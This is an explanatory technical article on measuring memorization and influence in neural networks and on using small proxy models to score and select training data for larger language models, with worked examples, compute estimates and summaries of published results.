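# Small proxy models for scoring memorization and selecting a larger language model's training data

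## Memorization scores, influence scores and proxy models

Data selection is the choice of which available examples a machine learning model trains on and how much each one counts. Developers of large language models face this choice at fine-tuning, when they take a model already trained on a vast body of general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers, to give it a particular skill or manner. The available examples form the candidate pool, which can contain millions of items, many of them repetitive and some of them wrong. One family of selection methods scores each example by how strongly a model memorizes it, or by how much it changes the model's behaviour elsewhere, and then keeps, drops or reweights examples accordingly. These scores can require far more computation than the training itself, so researchers often calculate them with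 a smaller model, the proxy model, and use them to choose the data for the larger one, the target model.

Most of these scores start from the loss of an example or from its gradient. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the loss of the example is the average over its positions. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model, showing how the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient.

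### Counterfactual memorization

A low loss on a training example does not establish that the model memorized it, since the example may simply be easy. Vitaly Feldman's proposal, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), was to ask what the model would have done without it. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, write the answer as a difference between two probabilities. For a training algorithm A, a dataset S, and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ:

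mem(A, S, i) = Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, where h is A's model from S) − Pr(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, where h is A's model from S without i)

The probabilities in the counterfactual memorization score are taken over the randomness in training, such as the starting values of the parameters. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate a high score with a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A network can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, but hardly any network would do so without training on it.

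*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) replaces the probability of a correct label with per-token accuracy, because a passage of text has no single label. Per-token accuracy is the fraction of tokens in a document that the model ranks as most likely when given the true preceding text.

Computing memorization scores directly from the definition requires new training runs for each example. Estimating the scores of n examples with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of n/σ² runs, or millions for 50,000 images and σ below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead draw t random subsets of the data, train one model on each, and use all the models to score every example. An example's estimated score is the average accuracy on it of the models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. This estimates a slightly different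 quantity, the example's expected memorization on a random smaller dataset.

Suppose that six models each train on about 70% of a pool, and that the example in question is an answer ten tokens long.

| Model | Was the example in its subset? | Tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | yes | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | no | 2 of 10 |
| 4 | yes | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | no | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | yes | 9 of 10 |

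The four models trained on the answer average 0.9 and the two that were not average 0.3, so the score is the difference, 0.6. The same six models can be regrouped to score the next example, so no further training is necessary. However, the second average is unreliable because it comes from only two models. If model 5 had happened to get eight tokens right, the score would have dropped to 0.4.

Feldman and Zhang prove that the expected squared error of a score estimated from t models is at most 1/(pt) + 1/((1−p)t) + e^(−pt/16)/2, where p is the smaller of the share of data included in each subset and the share left out. They chose 70% subsets as a compromise, because larger subsets come closer to the original definition but leave fewer models trained without any given example. With the 2,000 models they trained for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the bound puts the typical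 error at about 0.05 or less. With 100 models it guarantees only 0.35, which is close to useless. In practice, the ranking of examples stabilizes with far fewer models than the bound suggests. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, and compared the rankings from separate groups of those models. At 96 models per group, the rank correlation had already begun to level off near 1. Averaging over the many tokens of a document probably helps, because it makes each measurement less noisy than a single right-or-wrong label.

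### Verbatim memorization and influence

In everyday discussion of language models, "memorization" usually means that the model recites its training text. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define this precisely in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix and always choosing the most likely next token, produces the string exactly. For example, if the data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model produces the number when given the first four words, it has memorized the number verbatim. The test needs only one trained model, without a second one trained on data that omits the string. The result depends on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their test sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens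 of context, and 65% with 450.

Influence concerns the effect of one example on another. Zhang and colleagues define the influence of a training example x on an example x′ by the same comparison as before, now measured on x′:

infl(x ⇒ x′) = average performance on x′ of models trained with x − average performance on x′ of models trained without x

If x′ is x itself, the formula gives the counterfactual memorization score. If x′ stands for the test questions of a target task, the formula measures how much x helps with that task, which is usually what a developer most wants to know.

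Gradients give an approximation that takes less compute than retraining. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on example z. One training step of size η on z moves the parameters by −η g(z), and to a first approximation this changes the loss on another example z′ by −η g(z)·g(z′), where the dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients point the same way, training on z lowers the loss on z′. When z′ is z itself, the step lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient, which is the simplest form of the example's self-influence. *SoK* (2023), a review of the memorization literature, instead uses "self-influence" for the difference between training with and without the example. The gradient version only approximates that difference, because it estimates the effect of one more training step on the example rather than the effect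 of leaving the example out of training entirely.

These scores can rank the same two examples in opposite order. For example, a fine-tuning pool might contain 400 copies of one software licence header and a single correct question-and-answer pair in Faroese. The figures below are invented but typical of how the definitions behave.

| Score | One copy of the licence header | The only Faroese example |
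|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual memorization | about 0, because the other 399 copies teach the same text | 0.4, because accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.4 without it |
| Verbatim memorization | yes | no, because one wrong token breaks the match |
| Influence on a Faroese test question | about 0 | clearly positive |

Someone told to "remove what is memorized" would delete the header if they used one definition of memorization, and the only Faroese lesson in the pool if they used the other.

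Experiments show the same reversal. Carlini and colleagues found that the chance of extracting a sequence rises steadily with the number of its copies in the training data. Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39 among some 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found both patterns in one experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and followed three strings of different frequency. When they used a fixed loss threshold, a rough measure of recall, the model memorized the most common string first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual measure gave the reverse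 order, though they report an exception in another of their grammars.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched for documents that a 1B model could continue word for word, and many of the hits were licences and other boilerplate. A model can also recite text it never saw. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists sequences that a model still completed after a filter had removed them from its training data, including a run of calendar dates and a list of American presidents with their terms. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) tried to measure how often common text is mistaken for memorized text. They checked whether a supposedly memorized continuation stays probable after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. For the largest OPT and Llama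 models they tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that a verbatim test would flag were just common text.

The counterfactual score avoids that confusion but does not separate noise from rare, valid examples. It is high for both the cat labelled "chair" and the lone Faroese example, because neither is predictable from the rest of the data. Feldman's theory holds that a training algorithm cannot in general tell such cases apart, so accuracy on rare kinds of input requires memorizing some noise as well. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize much of the literature for still grouping rare, valid examples with noise. On ImageNet, at least, the value of the useful high-scoring examples outweighed the harm from the noise. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images with scores of 0.3 or more, about 32% of the total,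 test accuracy fell by roughly 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed equally many images at random.

That result is an average over photographs, and a high score doesn't guarantee anything about a single example. In Zhang and colleagues' text data, documents with memorization scores above 0.4 tended to influence any validation document less than documents with somewhat lower scores did, perhaps because many of the highest-scoring documents were low-quality text. The hardest documents had low scores because even models trained on them failed to learn them.

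### From scores to a training set

To select data with a proxy, the developer scores every example in the candidate pool with the proxy model, uses the scores to choose a subset or weight the examples, and then trains the target model on the result. The fair comparison is with the same target model trained on the full pool and on a random baseline, which is a randomly drawn subset of the same size.

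The middle step allows more choice than it seems to. Here are five examples and four ways to use their scores, assuming a high score is desirable.

| Example | Score | Tokens | Top two | One from each stratum | Weight | 300-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 400 | kept | | 1.73 | too long |
| B | 0.8 | 100 | kept | kept | 1.54 | kept |
| C | 0.5 | 150 | | | 0.96 | kept |
| D | 0.3 | 50 | | kept | 0.58 | kept |
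| E | 0.1 | 100 | | | 0.19 | |

Top-k selection keeps the k highest scorers, here A and B. Stratified sampling divides the examples into score bands, say A and B in the upper band and the other three in the lower, then draws at random from each. It might draw B and D. Both methods are forms of pruning, which removes examples from the pool. Reweighting keeps all five examples and multiplies the loss of each by a weight, in this case its score divided by the average score of 0.52. This doesn't reduce training on the target model, which still processes all 800 tokens. A supplies about 35% of the total weight if the training code averages the loss over examples, but two thirds if it averages over tokens, because A contains 400 of them.

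The last column replaces the number of examples with a token budget, a limit on the number of training tokens. Going down the ranking and skipping any example that does not fit selects B, C and D and leaves out the highest-scoring example. Stopping at the first example that does not fit would select nothing. Training compute scales with the number of tokens, so a token budget measures size better than a count of examples does. It also makes the comparison with random selection fairer. The top two examples contain 500 tokens, while a random pair from this pool contains 320 on average, so matching only the number of examples would give the selection method over 50% more text.

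How well a score works can depend on the rule used to select examples from its ranking. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7B model on different sets of 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000 and averaged its results over seven benchmarks. The model scored 34.2 points with the highest-loss examples, 39.4 with examples from the middle of the same ranking, and 40.9 with a random draw. For scores that tie each candidate to a particular test question, as influence scores do, they found that a round-robin worked best. This method goes through the test questions in turn and adds the best remaining candidate for each, so that no single question's candidates can fill the subset.

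Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, argue that training on the top of a ranking works poorly because the selected examples cover too little of the dataset's content. They kept the top percentages of three question-answering datasets by five measures of difficulty, and a random subset was often as good or better. They then sorted each dataset into clusters of similar content and measured how far each subset's mix of clusters departed from the full set's. Random subsets departed least, and larger departures went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations appear to pool subsets of different sizes. If so, size alone explains some of the effect, since a larger subset resembles the full set more closely and trains a better model anyway. Their direct test, drawing one example from each cluster without using difficulty scores,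 is more persuasive. This method matched or beat random selection on the single datasets and beat every other method at small percentages of a much more varied instruction mixture. Stratifying by score also helps preserve coverage, but less, because examples with equal scores may still all concern the same thing.

### What the scores cost

Suppose the candidate pool holds 50 million tokens and the target is a 7B model. Ivison and colleagues use a standard rule of thumb that training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token and running the model takes 2. One pass of fine-tuning over the full pool then takes 6 × 7 billion × 50 million, or 2.1 × 10¹⁸, operations.

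Computing exact leave-one-out scores is infeasible. If the average example has 500 tokens, the pool holds 100,000 examples, and leaving each out once would take about 100,000 fine-tunes, before any repeats to average out the noise. The subset estimator takes far less compute, and Zhang and colleagues' rankings began to stabilize at about 100 models. With 70% subsets, each model trains on 35 million tokens and must then run over the whole pool to measure the examples it didn't train on as well.

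| Job | Training | Running over the pool | Total, in full 7B fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full fine-tune at 7B | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | none | 1 |
| 100 models at 7B | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁹ | about 103 |
| 100 models at 0.5B | 1.05 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁸ | about 7 |

Scoring with the target model itself would take far more compute than it could save in training. A proxy with half a billion parameters reduces the compute for scoring fourteenfold, but scoring still takes about seven times as much as training on everything. With the compute for one full fine-tune, a developer could train and run thirteen such proxies, and only about four of them would have been trained without a given example. One set of scores could in principle serve several target models, which would spread the compute across them. For a single fine-tune, however, the estimator must also use less compute, which is the reason for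 substitutes that need one training run or none. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) similarly found that popular selection methods reduced the training data but did worse than simpler ones once the compute for selection was counted, although small models could usefully select data for a 70B model of the same family.

*Selection via Proxy* (Coleman, Yeh and colleagues, 2019), the early statement of the proxy idea for deep learning, saved computation by using both a smaller model and a score that needs only one training run. It built on work from 1994 in which a simple statistical classifier chose the training data for a model that needed more computation. The main target was an image-recognition network with 164 layers, which took four hours to train on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small labelled training images. The proxy had 20 layers and took about half an hour. Each image's score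 was its number of forgetting events, the times in training when the network gets the image wrong after having got it right. Coleman and colleagues kept the half of the images with the most forgetting events. The large network trained on that half with no significant increase in error, and the whole procedure, including training the proxy, took 2 hours and 20 minutes, a speed-up of about 1.6 times.

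The small network classified images less accurately than the large one, with an error of 7.6% against about 5%, but its ranking of the images was still useful. Coleman and colleagues found that networks of different depths agreed on the order of the examples about as well as two runs of the same network did. Every proxy method depends on this kind of agreement, called cross-scale transfer, which is the degree to which scores or subsets from one model size remain valid for another.

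Results were weaker on the other datasets. On Amazon product reviews sorted into positive and negative, a very simple text classifier took less than ten minutes to select 20% of the data for removal, and training without that data raised the target's error by 0.1 points. On ImageNet, removing a significant share of the images raised the target's error, though the selected subsets did beat random ones. On Amazon reviews with one to five stars, neither the proxy's scores nor the large model's own scores selected subsets that beat random sampling, so a more faithful proxy would not have helped.

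## Cheaper estimates of the leave-one-out memorization score

To use less compute than the subset estimator, the alternatives train a single network and record how it handles each example during training. Papers often call these measurements "proxies" for the memorization score, although they need not involve a smaller model.

### Learning speed and the consistency score

An example that resembles many others tends to have a gradient that points the same way as theirs. Training on the others then lowers its loss too, and the network learns it early. An example that has little in common with the rest depends on its own few training steps, so the network learns it late. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, tested whether this learning speed predicts how well networks do on an example they have not trained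 on. They measured the latter with a consistency score. For an image x with label y,

Cₙ(x, y) = Pr(a network trained on n random examples, not including x, predicts y for x)

and the score is the average of Cₙ over different values of n. At any one n, this is the probability that the definition in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* subtracts. Image classifiers usually fit nearly all of their training set, which puts the other probability in that definition close to 1. The memorization score is then roughly 1 − Cₙ.

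The consistency score itself takes a lot of compute. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, or 18,000 in all. They then compared simpler measures with the score. One network's confidence in the right label, averaged over the epochs so far, reached a rank correlation of about 0.9 with it. Counts of forgetting events did slightly worse and took more epochs to become useful, since a network can't forget an image before it has learned it. Distances between the images' raw pixels barely correlated with the score, at 0.15 or less.

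### Six stand-ins compared

*Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (Zhao and Triantafillou, 2024) compared six stand-ins for the Feldman–Zhang score with the score itself, using only image classifiers. The paper studies unlearning, which means making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. One unlearning method works better when it treats strongly and weakly memorized examples separately, so it needs a memorization score for each example.

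Four of the stand-ins are "learning events". After every epoch, the developer records a number for each image, then averages it over all epochs. The number can be the probability the network gives to the correct label (confidence), the highest probability it gives to any label (max confidence), or simply 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one (binary accuracy). It can also be the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, with the sign reversed so that a high value means the network is sure. These invented figures show why the average is useful:

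| Epoch | Ordinary image: confidence | Loss | Odd image: confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.57 |

By the last epoch the network is confident about both images, and only the history separates them clearly.

In hold-out retraining, the developer trains the finished network further on images it has not seen, in this case the test set, and measures how much its predicted probabilities for each original training image change. A large change suggests that the image is unusual and has little support in the new data. For data selection, the new images would have to come from outside the test set to keep the test fair.

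Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss bends when the input changes slightly, averaged over training. Computing it requires extra passes through the network for every image at every epoch. It also suits images better than text, because pixel values can be changed slightly and words can't.

The table gives each stand-in's rank correlation with the memorization score and the extra computing time, as a share of one ordinary training run.

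| Stand-in | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Extra time | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | −0.80 | 17% | −0.91 | 8% |
| Max confidence | −0.76 | 20% | −0.87 | 9% |
| Entropy | −0.75 | 27% | −0.80 | 12% |
| Binary accuracy | −0.71 | 17% | −0.89 | 7% |
| Hold-out retraining | 0.67 | 16% | 0.62 | 3% |
| Loss curvature | 0.69 | 197% | 0.70 | 243% |

The learning events correlate negatively with the memorization score because they are high for images the network learns early, which are the least memorized. Confidence was the best match on both datasets. Binary accuracy did nearly as well on CIFAR-100 but was the weakest learning event on CIFAR-10, perhaps because that network trained for only 30 epochs, which leaves many images with the same score.

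Zhao and Triantafillou's percentages imply that the memorization scores took nearly five days of computing for CIFAR-10 and almost eight months for CIFAR-100. Confidence added 73 seconds for CIFAR-10 and about eight and a half minutes for CIFAR-100.

The Feldman–Zhang scores are themselves estimates, so matching them is useful only to the extent that they are accurate. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) checked their accuracy by computing true leave-one-out scores for 150 random CIFAR-100 images. The Feldman–Zhang estimates closely tracked the true scores. The point in training after which a network always classified an image correctly also tracked the Feldman–Zhang estimates.

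A stand-in that correlated weakly with the memorization score could still work well in the unlearning tests. Zhao and Triantafillou used three of the stand-ins to pick out 1,000 images each with low, medium and high values, then had the model unlearn the three groups in turn. They rated the result from 0 to 1 by how closely the model's accuracy matched that of a model retrained without those images. On CIFAR-10, hold-out retraining had the weakest correlation of the six stand-ins, yet it did at least as well as confidence with all four unlearning algorithms (0.956 against 0.859 with one of them). The comparison is loose because the images to unlearn differed between stand-ins. Still, sorting examples into three groups requires a much less precise score than ranking them individually.

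### Cumulative sample loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an example's loss over the whole of training instead of averaging its confidence. If w_t stands for the model's parameters at step t, and training lasts T steps, the cumulative sample loss of example z is

CSL(z) = loss(w₀, z) + loss(w₁, z) + … + loss(w_{T−1}, z)

Dividing by T gives the average loss and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the invented example above, the averages are 0.20 and 1.57. The loss is more sensitive than confidence to changes at low probabilities. If the correct label's probability drops from 0.05 to 0.01, confidence falls by 0.04 but the loss rises by 1.6. Training computes these losses anyway, so the score needs only one ordinary run, compared with the 2,000 to 10,000 that Ravikumar and colleagues count for the Feldman–Zhang score.

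They also prove a link between the two, under common assumptions about training. For a group of examples,

average memorization ≤ (average CSL + β − ξ) / L

where β limits how much removing one example can change the loss, L is the largest possible loss, and ξ is an offset that brings the sum into the right range. This is an upper bound on a group average. It supports the idea that examples with low cumulative loss are little memorized, but an example with high cumulative loss may be one the model never learned at all.

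Cumulative loss had a Pearson correlation with the Feldman–Zhang scores of 0.79 on CIFAR-100 and 0.64 on ImageNet, compared with 0.17 and 0.50 for the loss at the end of training. However, its correlation fell to 0.40 among the 5,000 most memorized CIFAR-100 images and 0.21 among the 50,000 most memorized ImageNet images. Ravikumar and colleagues emphasize cosine similarity, which stays above 0.9 in both groups. That is weak evidence, because giving all those images the same score would also produce a high cosine similarity. Cumulative loss can find the heavily memorized part of a dataset but is poor at ranking the examples within it.

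*Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, a follow-up by the same group, instead accumulates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This method is about ten times faster than cumulative loss because training can stop early, when the overall size of the network's parameters peaks.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) used cumulative loss to select training data. In Waterbirds, one of its datasets, most landbirds appear against land and most waterbirds against water, so a network can do well on average by classifying the background. The network learns the background first, and a common bird in an unusual setting can get a higher loss than a rare bird in its usual one.

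They therefore train two networks. During the training of the first, they keep giving more weight to the images with the lowest loss, which makes it rely on the background. They then freeze it and add the logarithm of its predicted probabilities to the second network's outputs, which pushes the second network to learn the bird. Each network f gives every image its own score, the average loss over its T epochs:

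score_f(x) = (1/T) × [loss of f on x after epoch 1 + … + loss of f on x after epoch T]

The method first selects images that were hard for the background network, which it identifies by clustering their losses. It fills any remaining places with other images according to the second network's scores. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and misleading feature on which the final model is least accurate.

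| Dataset | All data | Random 10% | Random 10%, balanced by group | Two-network selection, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 62.2 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| cMNIST | 56.6 | 1.8 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
| MetaShift | 73.2 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 51.1 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, drawing equal numbers at random from each group did about as well. The scores' main benefit there was probably that they found the rare groups without group labels. On Waterbirds, the gain also came with a drop in average accuracy from 98.0% to 92.8%. Methods that give each image a single score were inconsistent. Keeping the images with the highest EL2N, a common measure of prediction error, gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on UrbanCars-B.

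### Scores for generated text

Per-token accuracy is one way to carry the score over to text. Another is the probability of the whole sentence, but this shrinks with length because it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, use the geometric mean instead. For a translation y with m tokens,

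p̄(y) = [p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(yₘ)]^(1/m)

which equals e^(−loss) when the loss is the average over tokens. Suppose that leaving a sentence pair out of training lowers the probability of each token from 0.9 to 0.8. With whole-sentence probabilities the memorization score would be 0.26 for a translation of five tokens and 0.015 for one of forty. With the geometric mean it is 0.1 for both.

For English to German, with 48 million sentence pairs, Dankers and Raunak trained ten models on random halves of the data, so five models trained on each pair and five did not. For four other translation directions, they used two models. The original model supplied the "trained with it" term, and a new model trained on 90% of the data supplied the "left out" term, so they could score only the remaining 10%.

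They call this "a rather coarse estimation". Suppose that retraining a model with a different random start typically changes a sentence's geometric mean by 0.1. The difference between two single models would then have a typical error of 0.14, compared with 0.06 for the difference between two averages of five. Dankers and Raunak sorted examples into bands such as 0.2 to 0.3, so an error of 0.14 could easily put a pair in the wrong band. The same two models also score every example, so if the new model is slightly worse overall, all the scores rise together.

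This noise matters less for comparing the averages of large groups, as they did, than for choosing individual examples. Someone who keeps the highest-scoring examples will disproportionately keep those whose scores were too high by chance. The two-model method is also not very efficient for scoring a whole pool. Leaving out each tenth in turn would take ten new models and the compute of nine full training runs, while training ten models on random halves takes the compute of five and gives less noisy scores.

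### The objection from random-label heads

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) argue that the Feldman–Zhang score doesn't directly measure memorization. They give every training image a fixed random label and attach an extra output layer trained to predict that label from the network's internal features. The rest of the network learns only the real classes. Because the random labels are unrelated to the images, the extra layer can succeed only if the features carry information specific to individual images.

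On CIFAR-100, images' random-label accuracies, averaged over 50 training runs, had almost no correlation (0.08) with their Feldman–Zhang scores. Noise does not explain the low correlation, because separate estimates of an image's random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9.

Their explanation is that the Feldman–Zhang score effectively measures whether a network can generalize to an example from the rest of the data. Like the copies of the licence header, two nearly identical pictures that look like nothing else in the dataset therefore both get low scores, even if the network memorizes them. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Learning speed tracks the memorization score about as well as it tracks the consistency score, which involves only networks that have not trained on the example.

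The objection is convincing about what the score measures, but it matters less for data selection. A developer deciding whether to drop an example wants to know whether the remaining data can replace it, which random-label accuracy does not measure. The near-duplicates do pose a practical problem, because each score assumes that everything else stays in the pool. If a developer drops all low-scoring examples at once, both pictures are removed, and the model loses whatever it would have learned from them. Keeping only one copy from each group of near-duplicates before scoring avoids the worst of this loss.

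### Selecting data with the stand-ins

A cut-off such as 0.3 on the Feldman–Zhang scale has no direct equivalent in average confidence or cumulative loss. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) also warns that the raw values of these substitute measures are on different scales. Ranking examples is safer than using raw values, and grouping them into broad bands is safer still, because cumulative loss is poor at ordering the most memorized examples.

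Whether to keep or drop the top band depends on the data. Jiang and colleagues removed images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, starting with those of lowest consistency. Accuracy rose at first, as mislabelled images were removed, but fell after about 10,000 removals, when they had begun to remove rare but correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, removing images in this order was no better than removing them at random. However, when they gave a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the proxies based on learning speed identified over 95% of those images.

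Becker and colleagues saw a similar split when they penalized a network for features that revealed the random labels. The penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on the full ImageNet but did not help on small fractions of it. On a version of ImageNet where some classes were made artificially rare, the network no longer learned classes with fewer than 80 training images.

Using the stand-ins on language models carries a further risk. They work on image classifiers partly because those networks train for many epochs and end up fitting almost every example, so one learned late is usually memorized. Language models are often fine-tuned for only a few epochs. After one epoch, the only loss recorded for an example dates from before the model learned from it, so it measures only difficulty. A garbled example that the model never learns would rank near the top by cumulative loss, though its memorization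 score is close to zero. Dankers and Raunak describe such cases in translation data, where pairs with low probabilities whether or not the model trained on them are typically misaligned, with a target that does not translate the source.

The stand-ins also require a training run over the whole candidate pool. For unlearning, that run has already happened, but for data selection, the developer hoped to avoid it. Using a small proxy model reduces the compute, since one training run of a 0.5B-parameter proxy takes about 7% of the compute of a full fine-tune of a 7B target with the same number of epochs. However, the scores then describe the proxy, which may treat the same examples differently from the target. In Dankers and Raunak's experiments, the large model reproduced sentence pairs with high memorization scores more often than pairs with low ones, while the smaller models reproduced them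 less often.

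## Predicting what a larger model will memorize from a smaller one

Comparing verbatim memorization directly tests whether a small model treats examples as a larger one does, and it requires only one trained model of each size. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, ran this test on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text in the same order. They had in mind an engineer whose training data includes a few passages, such as personal details, that the finished model must not recite, and who wants to predict from a smaller run whether it will.

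### Forecasting a 12B model

Biderman and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and compared its continuation with the original, position by position:

score = (1/N) × (number of positions i from 1 to N where S(M+i) = G(M+i))

Here S is the training sequence and G is the model's version of it. The prompt length M and the continuation length N are both 32 tokens. A model that gets 24 of the 32 tokens right scores 0.75, but only a score of 1 counts as memorization. By this standard, the 12B model had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences.

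They then used each smaller model's list of memorized sequences to predict the 12B model's list. Precision is the share of the smaller model's list that the 12B model also memorized. Recall is the share of the 12B model's list that the smaller model also memorized. The compute column below follows from the parameter counts, since every model trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model | Training compute, relative to 12B | Precision | Recall |
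|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 160M | 1.3% | 0.948 | 0.289 |
| 410M | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.0B | 8% | 0.931 | 0.512 |
| 1.4B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 2.8B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 6.9B | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |

The 12B model will almost certainly recite any passage that the 70M model recites. But the 70M model misses four fifths of what the 12B model memorizes, so the engineer learns very little when it fails to recite a passage. Missing a passage is also much worse than a false alarm, which wastes a small training run. After a miss, the engineer may train the large model in full and then find that it leaks private data. Biderman and colleagues therefore advised against using small models to predict what a larger one will memorize. They got much the same results with models trained on deduplicated text, and with a stricter test that required 64 matching tokens.

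They also tried predicting from checkpoints, copies of the 12B model saved partway through its training. The list from the checkpoint at about 16% of training had a recall of 0.50, and the list from the one at 58% had 0.71. The fully trained 6.9B model used about as much compute as the 58% checkpoint and did better. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) still cites the experiment as showing that checkpoints predict better than smaller, fully trained models. The corrected results support that claim only for forecasts using less than about 1% of the full run's compute.

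Checkpoints may contain more information than a list of the sequences the model recites perfectly. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked memorization in Pythia token by token and found that much of it develops before training step 20,000, well before the 32-token test detects it. A predictor can use these early signs, but it still requires part of the target model's training run.

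### Why small models miss so much

Recall is low mostly because the small models memorize few sequences, and much less because they memorize different ones from the larger model. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of sequences the smaller model memorized as a fraction of the number the larger one memorized. For the 70M model this is 0.197/0.956, or 0.21, so its recall could not have exceeded 0.21 even if the 12B model had memorized every sequence the 70M model did.

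The smaller list is nearly a subset of the larger one, and other experiments show the same nesting. In Carlini and colleagues' data, a 6B model had memorized 94% of the sequences that a 125M model had, while the 125M model had memorized only 31% of the sequences that the 6B model had. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, also found nesting after fine-tuning. Pythia 1.4B memorized 96% of what Pythia 1B did, and the 12B model memorized about 80% of what the 1.4B model did. When they fine-tuned the 1.4B model three times with different random seeds, it memorized some of the same sequences every time, so something about the text itself evidently makes it easy to memorize.

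The sequences that only large models memorize differ somewhat in kind from those that small models memorize. According to *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), rare sequences made up 4.49% of what the 70M Pythia model memorized and 11.34% of what the 12B model memorized. Small models could already continue repetitive patterns and number series almost as well as large ones. This is a problem for an engineer using a small model to predict what a larger one will memorize, since personal details are more likely to be rare than to follow a pattern.

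Nesting also does not seem to hold across model families. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models of similar size on the same data and found no overlap between the sequences they memorized. Measures of how compressible each text was agreed almost perfectly across the three families, and all three were more likely to memorize compressible text, but each memorized different sequences. This may be partly because each family divides text into tokens differently, so a 50-token prompt ends at a different word.

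### Ranking sequences by risk

A risk ranking can cover all the sequences, not only those the small model has memorized and can recite. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, produce such a ranking from the base model, the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. They compute six numerical features for each sequence in the fine-tuning data, and a classifier converts them into a risk score.

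| Feature | Calculation |
|---|---|
| zlib entropy | how far a standard compression program can shrink the text |
| Perplexity | e^(average loss per token) |
| Loss variance | variance of the loss across the tokens |
| Gradient norm | length of the gradient g |
| One-step loss change | L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) |
| Relative one-step change | the one-step loss change divided by L(θ) |

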